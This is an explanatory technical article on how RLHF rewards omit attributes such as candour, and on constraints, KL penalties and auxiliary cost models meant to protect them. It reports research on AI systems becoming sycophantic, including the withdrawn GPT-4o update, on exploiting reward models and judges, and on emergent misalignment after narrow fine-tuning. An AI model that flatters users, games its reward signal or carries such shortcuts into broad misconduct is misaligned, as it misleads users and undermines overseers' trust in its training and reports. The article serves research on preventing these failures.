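# Constrained and multi-objective RLHF for protecting attributes outside the main reward

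## How RLHF works and which attributes its reward leaves out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, then train the language model to score well on those predictions. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and Anthropic used it for its early assistants. The score covers only what the comparisons recorded, so other properties of the answers can improve or worsen during training without the score showing it. Constrained RLHF methods measure some of those properties separately and keep each one within a limit.

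Anthropic's early data show how a property can be left out of the reward. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a model and pick the "more helpful and honest" of two responses at each step. Each choice produced a single label, with no separate mark for honesty. Bai and colleagues did not expect the crowdworkers to check facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work.

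Candour, such as willingness to tell a user that their business plan has a flaw, is even easier to lose. If both answers praise the plan, the label carries no information about candour. If one answer points out the flaw and the rater picks the other because it is better organised, the label counts slightly against candour, whatever the rater thought of it. A property left out of the reward doesn't always get worse, though. Bai and colleagues' larger models improved on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

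### From comparisons to a trained policy

RLHF starts from a model that can already write usable answers. Developers make this model by pretraining a network to predict the next word in a large body of text, then fine-tuning it on examples of good answers. They freeze one copy, the reference policy (π_ref), and continue training another, the policy (π). In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the situation is a prompt x and the action is a whole response y.

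The next step is to collect preference pairs, which are widely used because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a data set of conversations with 1,500 people in 75 countries. When a user asked who the South African president is, one model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer and more cautious, and the label does not record which of these qualities mattered.

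The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into a score. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a rater preferring response y_w to response y_l depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. If the rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has a 73% chance of being preferred, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer is replaced with a single numerical output. Developers adjust its parameters to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The fitted r is the main reward.

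Because the formula uses only differences in reward, comparisons leave part of the reward undetermined. Adding the same constant to every answer's reward doesn't change the predicted choices. Now suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features of the response, r = η·φ(x, y). The predicted choice then depends on η·[φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l)], so any feature that has the same value in both answers of every pair cancels, and the data cannot determine its weight. The reward model will still score responses that differ on that feature, but the feature's effect on the score depends on how the network generalises, not on what raters chose.

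In the last stage the policy trains against the fitted reward, with a charge for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for each response to the reference policy's. A larger coefficient β keeps the policy closer to the reference. (Liu and colleagues write τ for this coefficient, and some papers use β for its inverse.) The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an approximation, and a policy that moves far from the reference can find responses that score well but read badly. The penalty applies to the policy's overall change, so particular attributes can still drift.

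Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is one of three algorithms common in the literature for this stage. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. PPO then raises the probability of responses that score higher than a separate value network predicted. It clips the ratio between new and old probabilities so that no single update changes the policy much.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for its R1 model, drops the value network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each against the group's average. Developers often pair it with rewards that a program can compute, such as whether code passes its tests.

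Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model. The penalised problem above has an exact solution, in which π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β). The reward can therefore be written in terms of the policy's probabilities. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula gives an ordinary classification loss on the preference pairs.

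Changing the algorithm does not restore a missing attribute, because PPO with a fitted reward and DPO learn from the same preference comparisons. A reward from a program that checks answers usually covers even fewer attributes. Liu and colleagues point out that such rewards do not directly encode safety or tone.

### How an attribute ends up outside the reward

An attribute is any measurable property of responses, such as length, harmfulness or agreement with the user. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) draws a distinction that helps show where attributes go missing. A data set's "measurable" preferences are features that differ between the two answers in a pair, and its "expressed" preferences are features that predict which answer the rater chose. Movva and colleagues trained a small network called a sparse autoencoder to describe the difference between the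 two answers with 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A language model then put each feature into words, and a regression estimated how much each one shifted the win rate with length held constant.

Some attributes never vary in the comparisons. If every pair contains two flattering answers, or two blunt ones, candour cancels out. The cause is how developers generate the candidate answers. PRISM and a second data set, Community Alignment, gave participants the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 models, and they differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment prompted one model for four answers with "diverse values", and its pairs differ in substance, for instance in how much weight they give to environmental concerns. Relabelling the pairs cannot add a contrast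 that the answers lack. A gap like this is hard to confirm, because the 32 features recover only about two-thirds of a conventional reward model's advantage over guessing. An attribute absent from the list may still vary in the data.

In other cases the attribute varies between answers, but raters give it little or no weight. This is true of the non-working links and of factual accuracy more generally. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) concludes that overall preference scores capture many kinds of error but under-represent factuality and inconsistency. This is partly because of assertiveness. When the researchers varied how confident the outputs sounded, the tone distorted the raters' judgement of errors. Something similar appears in data from LMArena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. Movva and colleagues estimate that refusing a request lowered an answer's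 win rate by 31 percentage points, while claiming to be able to generate images, when the other answer admitted being unable to, lowered it by 3. Because the pairs in these cases differ on the attribute, asking raters a more specific question could recover it.

The remaining possibility is that the attribute varies and raters respond to it, but they prefer answers with less of it. In Community Alignment, answers that framed things optimistically and left out criticism won 12 points more often, which is close to a direct penalty on candour. In the public release of Anthropic's data, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected won 14 points less often, although this feature combines honest doubt with evasion, and raters may have disliked only the evasion. These estimates are correlations, as Movva and colleagues acknowledge, but a reward model can learn a correlation as readily as a cause.

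Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false, is the case researchers have studied in most detail. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analyzes 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, using a language model to label each pair on 24 features. Answers that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. The estimates for explicit and implicit agreement were strongly correlated, so the size of either effect alone may be unreliable.

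*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that a gap in reward between agreeing with a mistaken user and correcting them can come only from comparisons between an answer that agrees and one that corrects. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, the direction of the gap depends on the average log-odds of the agreeing answer winning, which can favour a different side than the number of wins does. For example, ten equally likely agreeing answers might each be compared with the same correction. Nine of them win 60% of the time, and the tenth, perhaps because it is dangerous, wins 1% of the time. The average log-odds are about −0.09, so correction gets a higher average reward even though agreement wins most of the comparisons.

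Real reward models often score agreement with a user's false claim above a correction. Shapira and colleagues tested this on factual questions in which the user had suggested something false, scoring 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Because the researchers instructed a model to write both kinds of answer, the figure describes how the reward models score answers, not what a policy would say without those instructions.

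Raters may prefer agreement to the truth because agreement feels supportive, and because a rater who shares the user's misconception will mistake the correction for an error. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest where the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers. Nobody has confirmed this, but Bai and colleagues did have the same people write the prompts and judge the answers when they collected their data.

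### The constrained problem

The constrained approach leaves the main reward as it is and adds a separate score for each attribute that the developers want to keep. Write a_j(x, y) for the score of attribute j and b_j for its threshold, the level that the average score must reach:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[a_j(x,y)\big] \ge b_j \;\text{ for every } j$$

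The averages are taken over prompts and the policy's own responses. If a score measures something undesirable, such as harmfulness, it is a cost and the inequality is reversed. A protected attribute is one with its own score and threshold. An unlisted attribute is one that matters but that nobody has named, so it does not appear in the formula. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) states the problem slightly more generally, with a weighted sum of several rewards as the main reward.

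A Markov decision process describes an agent that moves between states by taking actions and collects rewards on the way. A constrained Markov decision process, the subject of Eitan Altman's book of that name, adds one or more costs and allows only policies whose expected total for each cost stays within a set limit. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this framework to language models, with harmfulness as the cost. Treating the prompt as the state and the complete response as a single action simplifies the constraint, because the expected total cost becomes the average cost of a response. Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint for every individual response, then relaxed it to an average because reinforcement learning cannot readily guarantee safety for every response a policy might give.

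A developer can therefore keep an attribute from getting worse in three ways, each of which requires a different decision in advance.

| Control | What the developer specifies | What the developer finds out only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | A reference policy and one coefficient, β | How far each attribute moved |
| Fixed-weight sum | A score for each attribute and a weight for each score | The level each attribute reached |
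| Constraint | A score for each attribute and a threshold for each score | How much main reward the threshold cost |

The controls can be combined, and the problem that Li and colleagues state includes all of them. Constraints and fixed-weight sums are also more similar than the table suggests. If the policy could be any probability distribution, and some policy met every threshold with some margin, then the solution of the constrained problem would also maximise some weighted sum of the same scores under the same KL penalty. The developer does not know the right weights beforehand, so constrained training searches for them, typically by raising a weight while its threshold is violated. Setting a threshold is often more natural than setting an exchange rate between candour and helpfulness, but a score fitted only to comparisons has no natural zero, so a threshold on it means little until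 the scale is tied to a reference point.

An OpenAI update shows how reward weights can go wrong and what a threshold depends on. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and published no reward weights, so the contribution of the thumbs ratings remains uncertain. A threshold on sycophancy would not have depended on the balance between signals, but it would have required a sycophancy score. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation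 that tracked sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discouraged it.

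## What the KL penalty limits and what it lets drift

The KL penalty penalises only the policy's total change, so how much a particular attribute changes depends on how the reward scores the responses that have it. In an idealised version of training, an exact formula gives that attribute's change.

### The ideal policy under the penalty

DPO relies on the exact solution of the penalised problem. For a single prompt x, and a policy that can assign any probability to any response, that solution is

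$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x), and substituting that into the penalised objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

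The policy affects only the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so π* is the unique best policy. It multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Statisticians call this an exponential tilt, and a smaller β makes it steeper.

Two responses with the same reward keep the same odds relative to each other, whatever the value of β. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) applies this to training where a program accepts or rejects each answer. The ideal policy gives the accepted answers more total probability but keeps their proportions the same. Any answers the program wrongly accepts therefore make up the same share of the accepted ones after training as before.

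### Covariance with the reward

Now let g(x, y) be the attribute of interest, for instance 1 if the answer agrees with a user's false claim and 0 if it doesn't. Its average under the ideal policy is the reference policy's average of g·exp(r/β), divided by Z(x). Subtracting the attribute's original average leaves a covariance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\;e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

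Shapira and colleagues prove this identity in their work on sycophancy, where β is the inverse of the coefficient used here. When the penalty is strong, the right-hand side is approximately Cov(g, r)/β. A binary attribute then becomes more common if responses with it have a higher average reward than responses without it, and less common if their average reward is lower.

If the attribute is statistically independent of the reward among the reference policy's responses, the covariance is zero and the attribute's frequency doesn't change, however small β is. Equal average rewards don't guarantee this. Suppose answers without an attribute all score 0, while half of those with it score +1 and half score −1. Both groups average 0, but at β = 0.5 the tilt multiplies the weight of the high-scoring answers by 7.4 and that of the low-scoring ones by 0.14, an average of about 3.8. An attribute that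 started in 20% of answers ends up in 48%. Shapira and colleagues similarly warn that a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can make agreement more common even where correction has the higher average reward.

The shift in a binary attribute also contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the attribute's rate under the reference policy. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident enough in the facts that it almost never agrees with a false claim has little sycophancy to amplify. This protection weakens as the reward advantage grows relative to β. With a reward advantage of 0.5 and β = 0.1, an attribute found in one answer in a thousand rises to about 13% of answers.

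Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of the shift with best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. They first grouped questions containing a false suggestion by whether agreeing or correcting answers had the higher average reward, measured on a different model's answers. As N grew, agreement became more common where agreeing answers had the higher average and less common where correcting answers did. Like penalised training, best-of-N shifts probability towards high-reward answers, and a similar covariance formula describes it, though the two procedures differ.

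### How much drift a small amount of KL allows

Suppose that 20% of the reference policy's answers flatter the user, that flattery adds 0.5 to an answer's reward, and that the rest of the reward is independent of flattery. The odds of flattery start at 0.25, and the tilt multiplies them by exp(0.5/β). At β = 0.5 the odds rise to 0.68, so 40% of answers flatter the user. At β = 0.1 the odds rise to 37, so 97% do.

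The table also lists the KL this change uses, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The last column shows a desirable quality, such as catching the user's mistakes, that also starts at 20% but raises the reward by one point.

| β | Rate of flattery (worth 0.5) | KL from the change in flattery | Rate of the desirable quality (worth 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20% | 0 | 20% |
| 1.74 | 25% | 0.007 nats | 31% |
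| 0.5 | 40% | 0.11 nats | 65% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 1.45 nats | Nearly 100% |

Raising the share of flattering answers from 20% to 97% increases the average reward by 0.39 but adds a KL penalty of only about 0.15 (a coefficient of 0.1 times a divergence of 1.45 nats). Keeping the best of ten answers produces a similar divergence, about 1.4 nats, according to the formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Even if every answer became flattering, the change in flattery would contribute no more than log 5, or 1.61 nats, to the divergence.

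A developer who used only the KL penalty to keep flattery at 25% would need a β of about 1.74 and would lose most of the improvement in the desirable quality. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward of every flattering answer would avoid that loss, leaving flattery at 20% with β still at 0.1, but someone would first have to identify flattery as a problem and detect it in answers.

Watching the total KL during training wouldn't reveal the problem either, because developers usually average it over many prompts. If only one prompt in a hundred invites flattery, the move from 20% to 97% on those prompts adds about 0.015 nats to the average, which is easy to miss among the larger amounts added by changes in format and style.

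### Shared parameters and unseen prompts

The ideal policy treats every prompt separately, but a real language model uses the same parameters for all prompts. An update that raises the probability of one answer therefore also changes the probabilities of answers to other prompts. Entanglement is this effect of training one behaviour on another.

Li and colleagues use an established formula that separates these effects. Suppose training moves the parameters in very small steps along the gradient of the average reward over N prompts. The probability of response y to prompt x then changes at the rate

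$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x'}\mathrm{Cov}_{y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x')}\Big[r(x',y'),\;K\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)\Big]$$

K is the inner product of the gradients of log π(y|x) and log π(y′|x′). It is positive when a small parameter change that makes y′ more likely on prompt x′ also makes y more likely on prompt x. The change in log π(y|x) is again a covariance with the reward, but now every training prompt contributes. The probabilities of two answers to x with equal rewards can drift apart because one answer's gradient is more closely aligned with those of high-reward answers to other prompts.

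In this formula, the penalty replaces the reward r with r − β log(π/π_ref) on each training prompt. For a prompt outside the training set, every term in the sum comes from other prompts, and none involves the reference policy's answer to that prompt. The penalty therefore does not measure drift on that prompt, though it can still reduce it indirectly by making the updates smaller.

To isolate the effect of sharing, Li and colleagues built a setting small enough to calculate every probability exactly. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems, choosing among the 100 two-digit strings. For each problem, the checking program accepted the right answer and one chosen wrong answer. This wrong answer was specific to each problem in one condition and the same for all 64 problems in another. The program's error rate was identical in both conditions.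 These runs maximised the reward alone, with no KL term.

Before training, about 13% of the probability on accepted answers went to wrong ones. After training, this share was 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer and 16% when all the problems had the same one. Training on problems where a string was rejected also lowered its probability on the other problems, but the shared string was accepted on every problem, so nothing lowered its probability. When Li and colleagues repeated the training with separate parameters for each problem, starting from the same probabilities, it made almost no difference whether the problems shared a wrong answer.

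The direction of the drift was less consistent than this contrast. The 16% is an average over ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median below the starting level. Tripling the learning rate raised the wrong share by 60 percentage points on average, and it rose in all ten runs. The policy with separate parameters also departed from the ideal, because gradient training favours whichever of two equally rewarded answers is already more likely. The toy multiplication model shows that equal rewards on a prompt don't guarantee equal treatment of its answers once training on other prompts can interfere, but we can't use it to estimate how large these effects are in a chatbot.

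### Narrow training with broad effects

Larger models offer more striking cases. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training on a narrow set of bad examples can change a model's behaviour far outside that set, which they called emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer ordinary coding requests with code containing hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday question about lifestyle. Later researchers produced the effect in models as small as half a billion parameters, and with training data as innocuous as unpopular aesthetic preferences.

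*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a replication in which Llama-3.3-70B was fine-tuned on risky financial data. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7%, and its average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2. Its honesty score on the MASK benchmark fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

The same researchers then tried to repair the model by adding a vector associated with honesty to its internal activations as it generated answers. One version raised the honesty score to 79.4%, well above its original level, but 24.2% of answers were still misaligned. Another brought honesty to 74.6% and misalignment to 20.8%. The repair undid only part of the wider damage, even when it more than restored honesty.

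Shared internal structure is a plausible cause. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared models' activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. The shifts on training and evaluation prompts had moderate to high overlap, as expected if the same parameter change caused both. The overlap does not prove a shared cause, and misalignment varied across questions, so entanglement does not carry every change over to all other behavior. Soligo and colleagues, cited by Kaczér and colleagues, found that a model can become generally misaligned with a smaller parameter change than it needs to become misaligned in one domain only. If that is right, narrow misalignment is harder to learn than general misalignment, even when the training data cover only the narrow domain.

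These experiments mostly used supervised fine-tuning on chosen examples rather than RLHF. The closest evidence from reinforcement learning is Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking, where a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. Li and colleagues cite it as evidence that reward hacking in production training generalises into broader misalignment. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific explanation for such findings, which remains a hypothesis: a model that practises shortcuts learns to treat the evaluator as something separate from the task, and carries that habit into other settings.

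### Tests of the penalty against flawed rewards

Researchers have also tested how well the penalty does its original job, which is to keep the policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI ran the classic test in 2022. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a large reward model stand in for human judgement. They called its scores the gold scores. They used it to label comparisons, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and then trained policies against the smaller models with PPO. With d as the square root of the KL from the starting policy, the gold score followed

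$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where a and b are constants fitted to each set-up. The gold score rises, peaks where log d = a/b − 1, and falls, while the score from the smaller reward model keeps climbing.

Gao and colleagues found that, whatever the penalty's coefficient, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect on that score as ending training early. At a given distance, the penalised runs scored higher on the smaller reward model but not measurably higher on the gold one, so the misleading gap between the two scores was larger. They warned that the result might be sensitive to their training settings. They also noted that a well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget, as in the flattery example.

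A more recent test supports the same conclusion. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge that scored answers from 0 to 9. They had fine-tuned the judge on scores from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which they also used to evaluate the results. The policy showed similar reward hacking under that evaluation at every KL weight they tried (0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1).

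The sweep covers a narrower range of penalty strengths than its KL weights suggest. The training algorithm, GRPO, rescales rewards within each group of answers, so one unit of reward is roughly one standard deviation. At a weight of 0.1, the ideal policy would still multiply the odds of an answer one unit better by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The sweep is good evidence that small KL weights don't prevent reward hacking in this setting. It remains unknown whether a much stronger penalty would have prevented it, and how much of the intended improvement would have remained.

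### Catastrophic Goodhart

In theory, the penalty can also fail completely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the measured reward as true quality plus an error, and analyzes the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are less rare than under any exponential distribution. Formally, a random quantity X is heavy-tailed when e^{st}·P(X > t) grows without limit as t increases, for every s > 0, where P(X > t) is the chance that X exceeds t.

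When the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, a new policy can provably reach an arbitrarily high average reward while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily small. It does this by shifting a little probability to responses with extremely high scores. Suppose the chance that a response scores above t is 1/t². Scores above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million responses and average 20,000. A policy that produces them once in a thousand responses gains about 20 points of average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats. If the chance of exceeding t were e^(−t) instead, making scores above 10,000 that common would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

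Kwa and colleagues extend the proof to language models, where each step adds a token and the reward depends only on the finished text. If true quality is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve enormous reward with answers that are no better on average than the reference policy's. These policies stay so close to the reference policy that a KL monitor would not detect the problem.

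The same paper also contains a result in the penalty's favour. If quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the ideal policy's true quality grows without bound as β shrinks towards zero. The argument therefore depends on whether reward models' errors are light-tailed and whether it is fair to assume they are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think real errors are not independent of quality.

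Their measurements of the tails were reassuring. They scored 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 7B-chat with the Starling 7B-alpha reward model, and the rewards looked approximately normal, and so light-tailed. They also searched directly for token sequences with extreme rewards. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward while adding more than 13 nats of KL divergence. These tests covered two fairly small reward models and measured total reward, so the tails of the error have to be inferred.

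Catastrophic Goodhart is better read as a warning about future reward sources than as an explanation of current failures. Capping the reward rules out the theorem's unlimited gains. But Liu and colleagues' policies exploited a judge that could give at most 9 points, so ordinary errors in a bounded score can still do plenty of damage.

### Protection without a list

One argument for the KL penalty is that it limits change in every attribute, including those developers haven't thought of, which no finite set of thresholds can do. If the policy's total KL from the reference is d, then the KL between any attribute's old and new rates can't exceed d. For example, if an attribute appears in 20% of the reference's answers on the training prompts, a total KL of 0.11 nats guarantees that it appears in no more than about 40% of the policy's answers on those prompts.

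The KL bound limits an attribute's drift tightly only when the total KL divergence is small. At 1.61 nats, an attribute that started in one answer in five could appear in every answer. At 6 nats, roughly the divergence produced by picking the best of 1,000 answers, an attribute could go from one answer in 400 to all of them. Training that changes a model enough to be worthwhile may therefore diverge so far that the bound gives little protection.

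In practice the penalty can do better than this worst case, because the reward does not target most attributes. The most encouraging evidence comes from Kaczér and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on four narrow data sets known to cause emergent misalignment, covering code, law, medicine and security, and compared several defences. One was a KL penalty relative to the original model, calculated only on the fine-tuning data. It was quite effective at suppressing the broad misalignment, even though those data did not include the questions that revealed it.

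The penalty also stopped the models from learning the narrow behaviour in the fine-tuning data, and it performed poorly on a harmless arithmetic task that required answers unlike the original model's. This suggests that it prevented wider misalignment largely by keeping the models from learning what the data taught. That is useful when the data teaches insecure code, but not when a customer wants the model to learn something new. Mixing in selected examples of good behaviour worked best overall in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison. They also cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that a small amount of further training without the penalty was enough for misalignment to generalise.

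## Measuring a protected attribute with an auxiliary model

Unlike the KL penalty, a threshold requires a score for the attribute it protects. A developer who wants to protect candour or harmlessness therefore has to score the policy's responses for that attribute during training.

A program can measure some attributes directly. Length, for example, is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a response, and a count has no modelling errors to exploit. Most attributes need an auxiliary model. Developers can train a classifier on yes-or-no labels, such as whether an answer is harmful. They can collect comparisons on one narrow question and fit a model to them, as they do for the main reward. Or they can define the attribute with a set of rules and have a language model check each response against them.

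### Safe RLHF's cost model

The cost model that Dai and colleagues built for Safe RLHF learns from both safety labels and harmlessness rankings. Crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, and an answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. In one example, a user asks how to become a serial killer, and one answer refuses while the other starts to lay out a plan. The plan ranks higher for helpfulness and the refusal ranks higher for harmlessness, but a single ranking could record only one of these judgements.

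Asking about helpfulness and safety separately also produced more consistent labels. Annotators agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. When researchers inspected a tenth of the work, they approved at least 90% of the separate labels but less than 80% of the overall preferences.

Rankings alone don't fix a zero, so they can't show where harm begins, as Dai and colleagues point out in their conference slides. Their loss therefore combines the rankings with the safety labels:

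$$\mathcal{L}_C=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(x,y_w)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

C is the cost, y_w is the more harmful response of the pair, and s is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the usual ranking loss. The other terms compare each response with a virtual response y₀ that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. Nobody has to write y₀, because the formula uses only its cost. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a response y to prompt x is more harmful than y₀ is σ(C(x, y) − 0) = σ(C(x, y)). An unsafe label therefore counts as a win against y₀ and a safe label as a loss.

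The virtual response sets the zero point of the scale, so an answer with a cost of 0 is as likely to be labelled unsafe as safe. A cost of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance of an unsafe label, and a cost of −2 to a 12% chance. The loss assumes that the same scale fits both safety labels and harm rankings. For example, if two answers have costs of 3 and 1, annotators should label them unsafe 95% and 73% of the time, and should rank the first as more harmful 88% of the time. The zero point also depends on the 14 harm categories, since an answer whose only harm falls outside them counts as safe.

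Dai and colleagues trained new models in each of three rounds, plus a final pair of models on data from all three. The cost models ranked pairs of responses correctly 70 to 76% of the time. Disagreement among annotators limits this accuracy. If each annotator independently matches some underlying ranking with the same probability, the annotators' 66.53% agreement implies a match rate of about 79%, and no model could do better than that against one annotator's labels.

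The cost models classified answers as safe or unsafe with 84 to 96% accuracy. Accuracy was highest in the first round, when the answers came from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. It fell to about 85% in the later rounds, which used answers from safer policies and prompts that researchers had written to provoke harm.

An error rate of 15% matters more as the policy improves. Suppose 2% of a policy's answers are harmful, and the cost model misclassifies 15% of the harmful answers and 15% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 16% of all answers, and nine in ten of those would be harmless. Training would then mostly push the policy away from harmless answers.

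Dai and colleagues also tried using a plain safety classifier's logits (the raw scores behind its probabilities) as the cost. This improved harmlessness much less, according to GPT-4's comparisons of the resulting models. A likely reason is that a classifier's loss has little effect on an answer's score once the classifier labels the answer confidently and correctly. Unlike rankings, the loss contains no information about which of two clearly harmful answers is worse, so the scores may not reward a policy for moving from very harmful to slightly harmful answers.

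### ODIN's two-headed reward model

RLHF often makes answers longer without making them better, even though length is easy to measure. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by changing the main reward instead of adding a constraint. Raters had preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that people wrote and ranked, and an ordinary reward model learned to favour length.

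ODIN's reward model has two outputs, or heads, which read the same internal features. One head, r_Q, is meant to score quality, and the other, r_L, to absorb the effect of length. The usual ranking loss applies to their sum. A second loss controls how each head correlates with the length L(y) across a batch of responses, where ρ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{length}}=\big|\rho\big(r_Q(x,y),L(y)\big)\big|-\rho\big(r_L(x,y),L(y)\big)$$

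Minimising this loss drives the quality head's correlation with length towards zero and the length head's towards one. A third loss pushes the heads' weight vectors towards orthogonality, and normalising the weights prevents the quality head from meeting both conditions by shrinking its weights to zero. After fitting the model, the researchers discard the length head and train the policy on the quality head alone.

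| Reward model | Rank correlation with length (Kendall's τ) | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy where the longer answer won | Accuracy where the shorter answer won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.422 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 0.008 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The correlation almost disappears, and accuracy falls by one point. But ODIN still does worse than guessing when raters preferred the shorter answer. This may be because the loss measures correlation across answers to many different prompts, so ODIN can still tend to score the longer of two answers to the same prompt higher.

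Even so, eight college students preferred policies trained with ODIN to those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty, when the policies compared gave answers of similar average length. The ODIN policies also did better in GPT-4's judgements.

ODIN removes one reason for answers to grow longer, whereas a constraint limits their average length whatever the cause. With ODIN, length can still change if better answers happen to be longer or if training on other prompts has side effects. ODIN therefore suits an attribute that biases the reward but does not need to stay at a fixed level. It is less suited to protecting candour, because criticism could still disappear for other reasons even if a similar procedure removed a reward model's bias against it.

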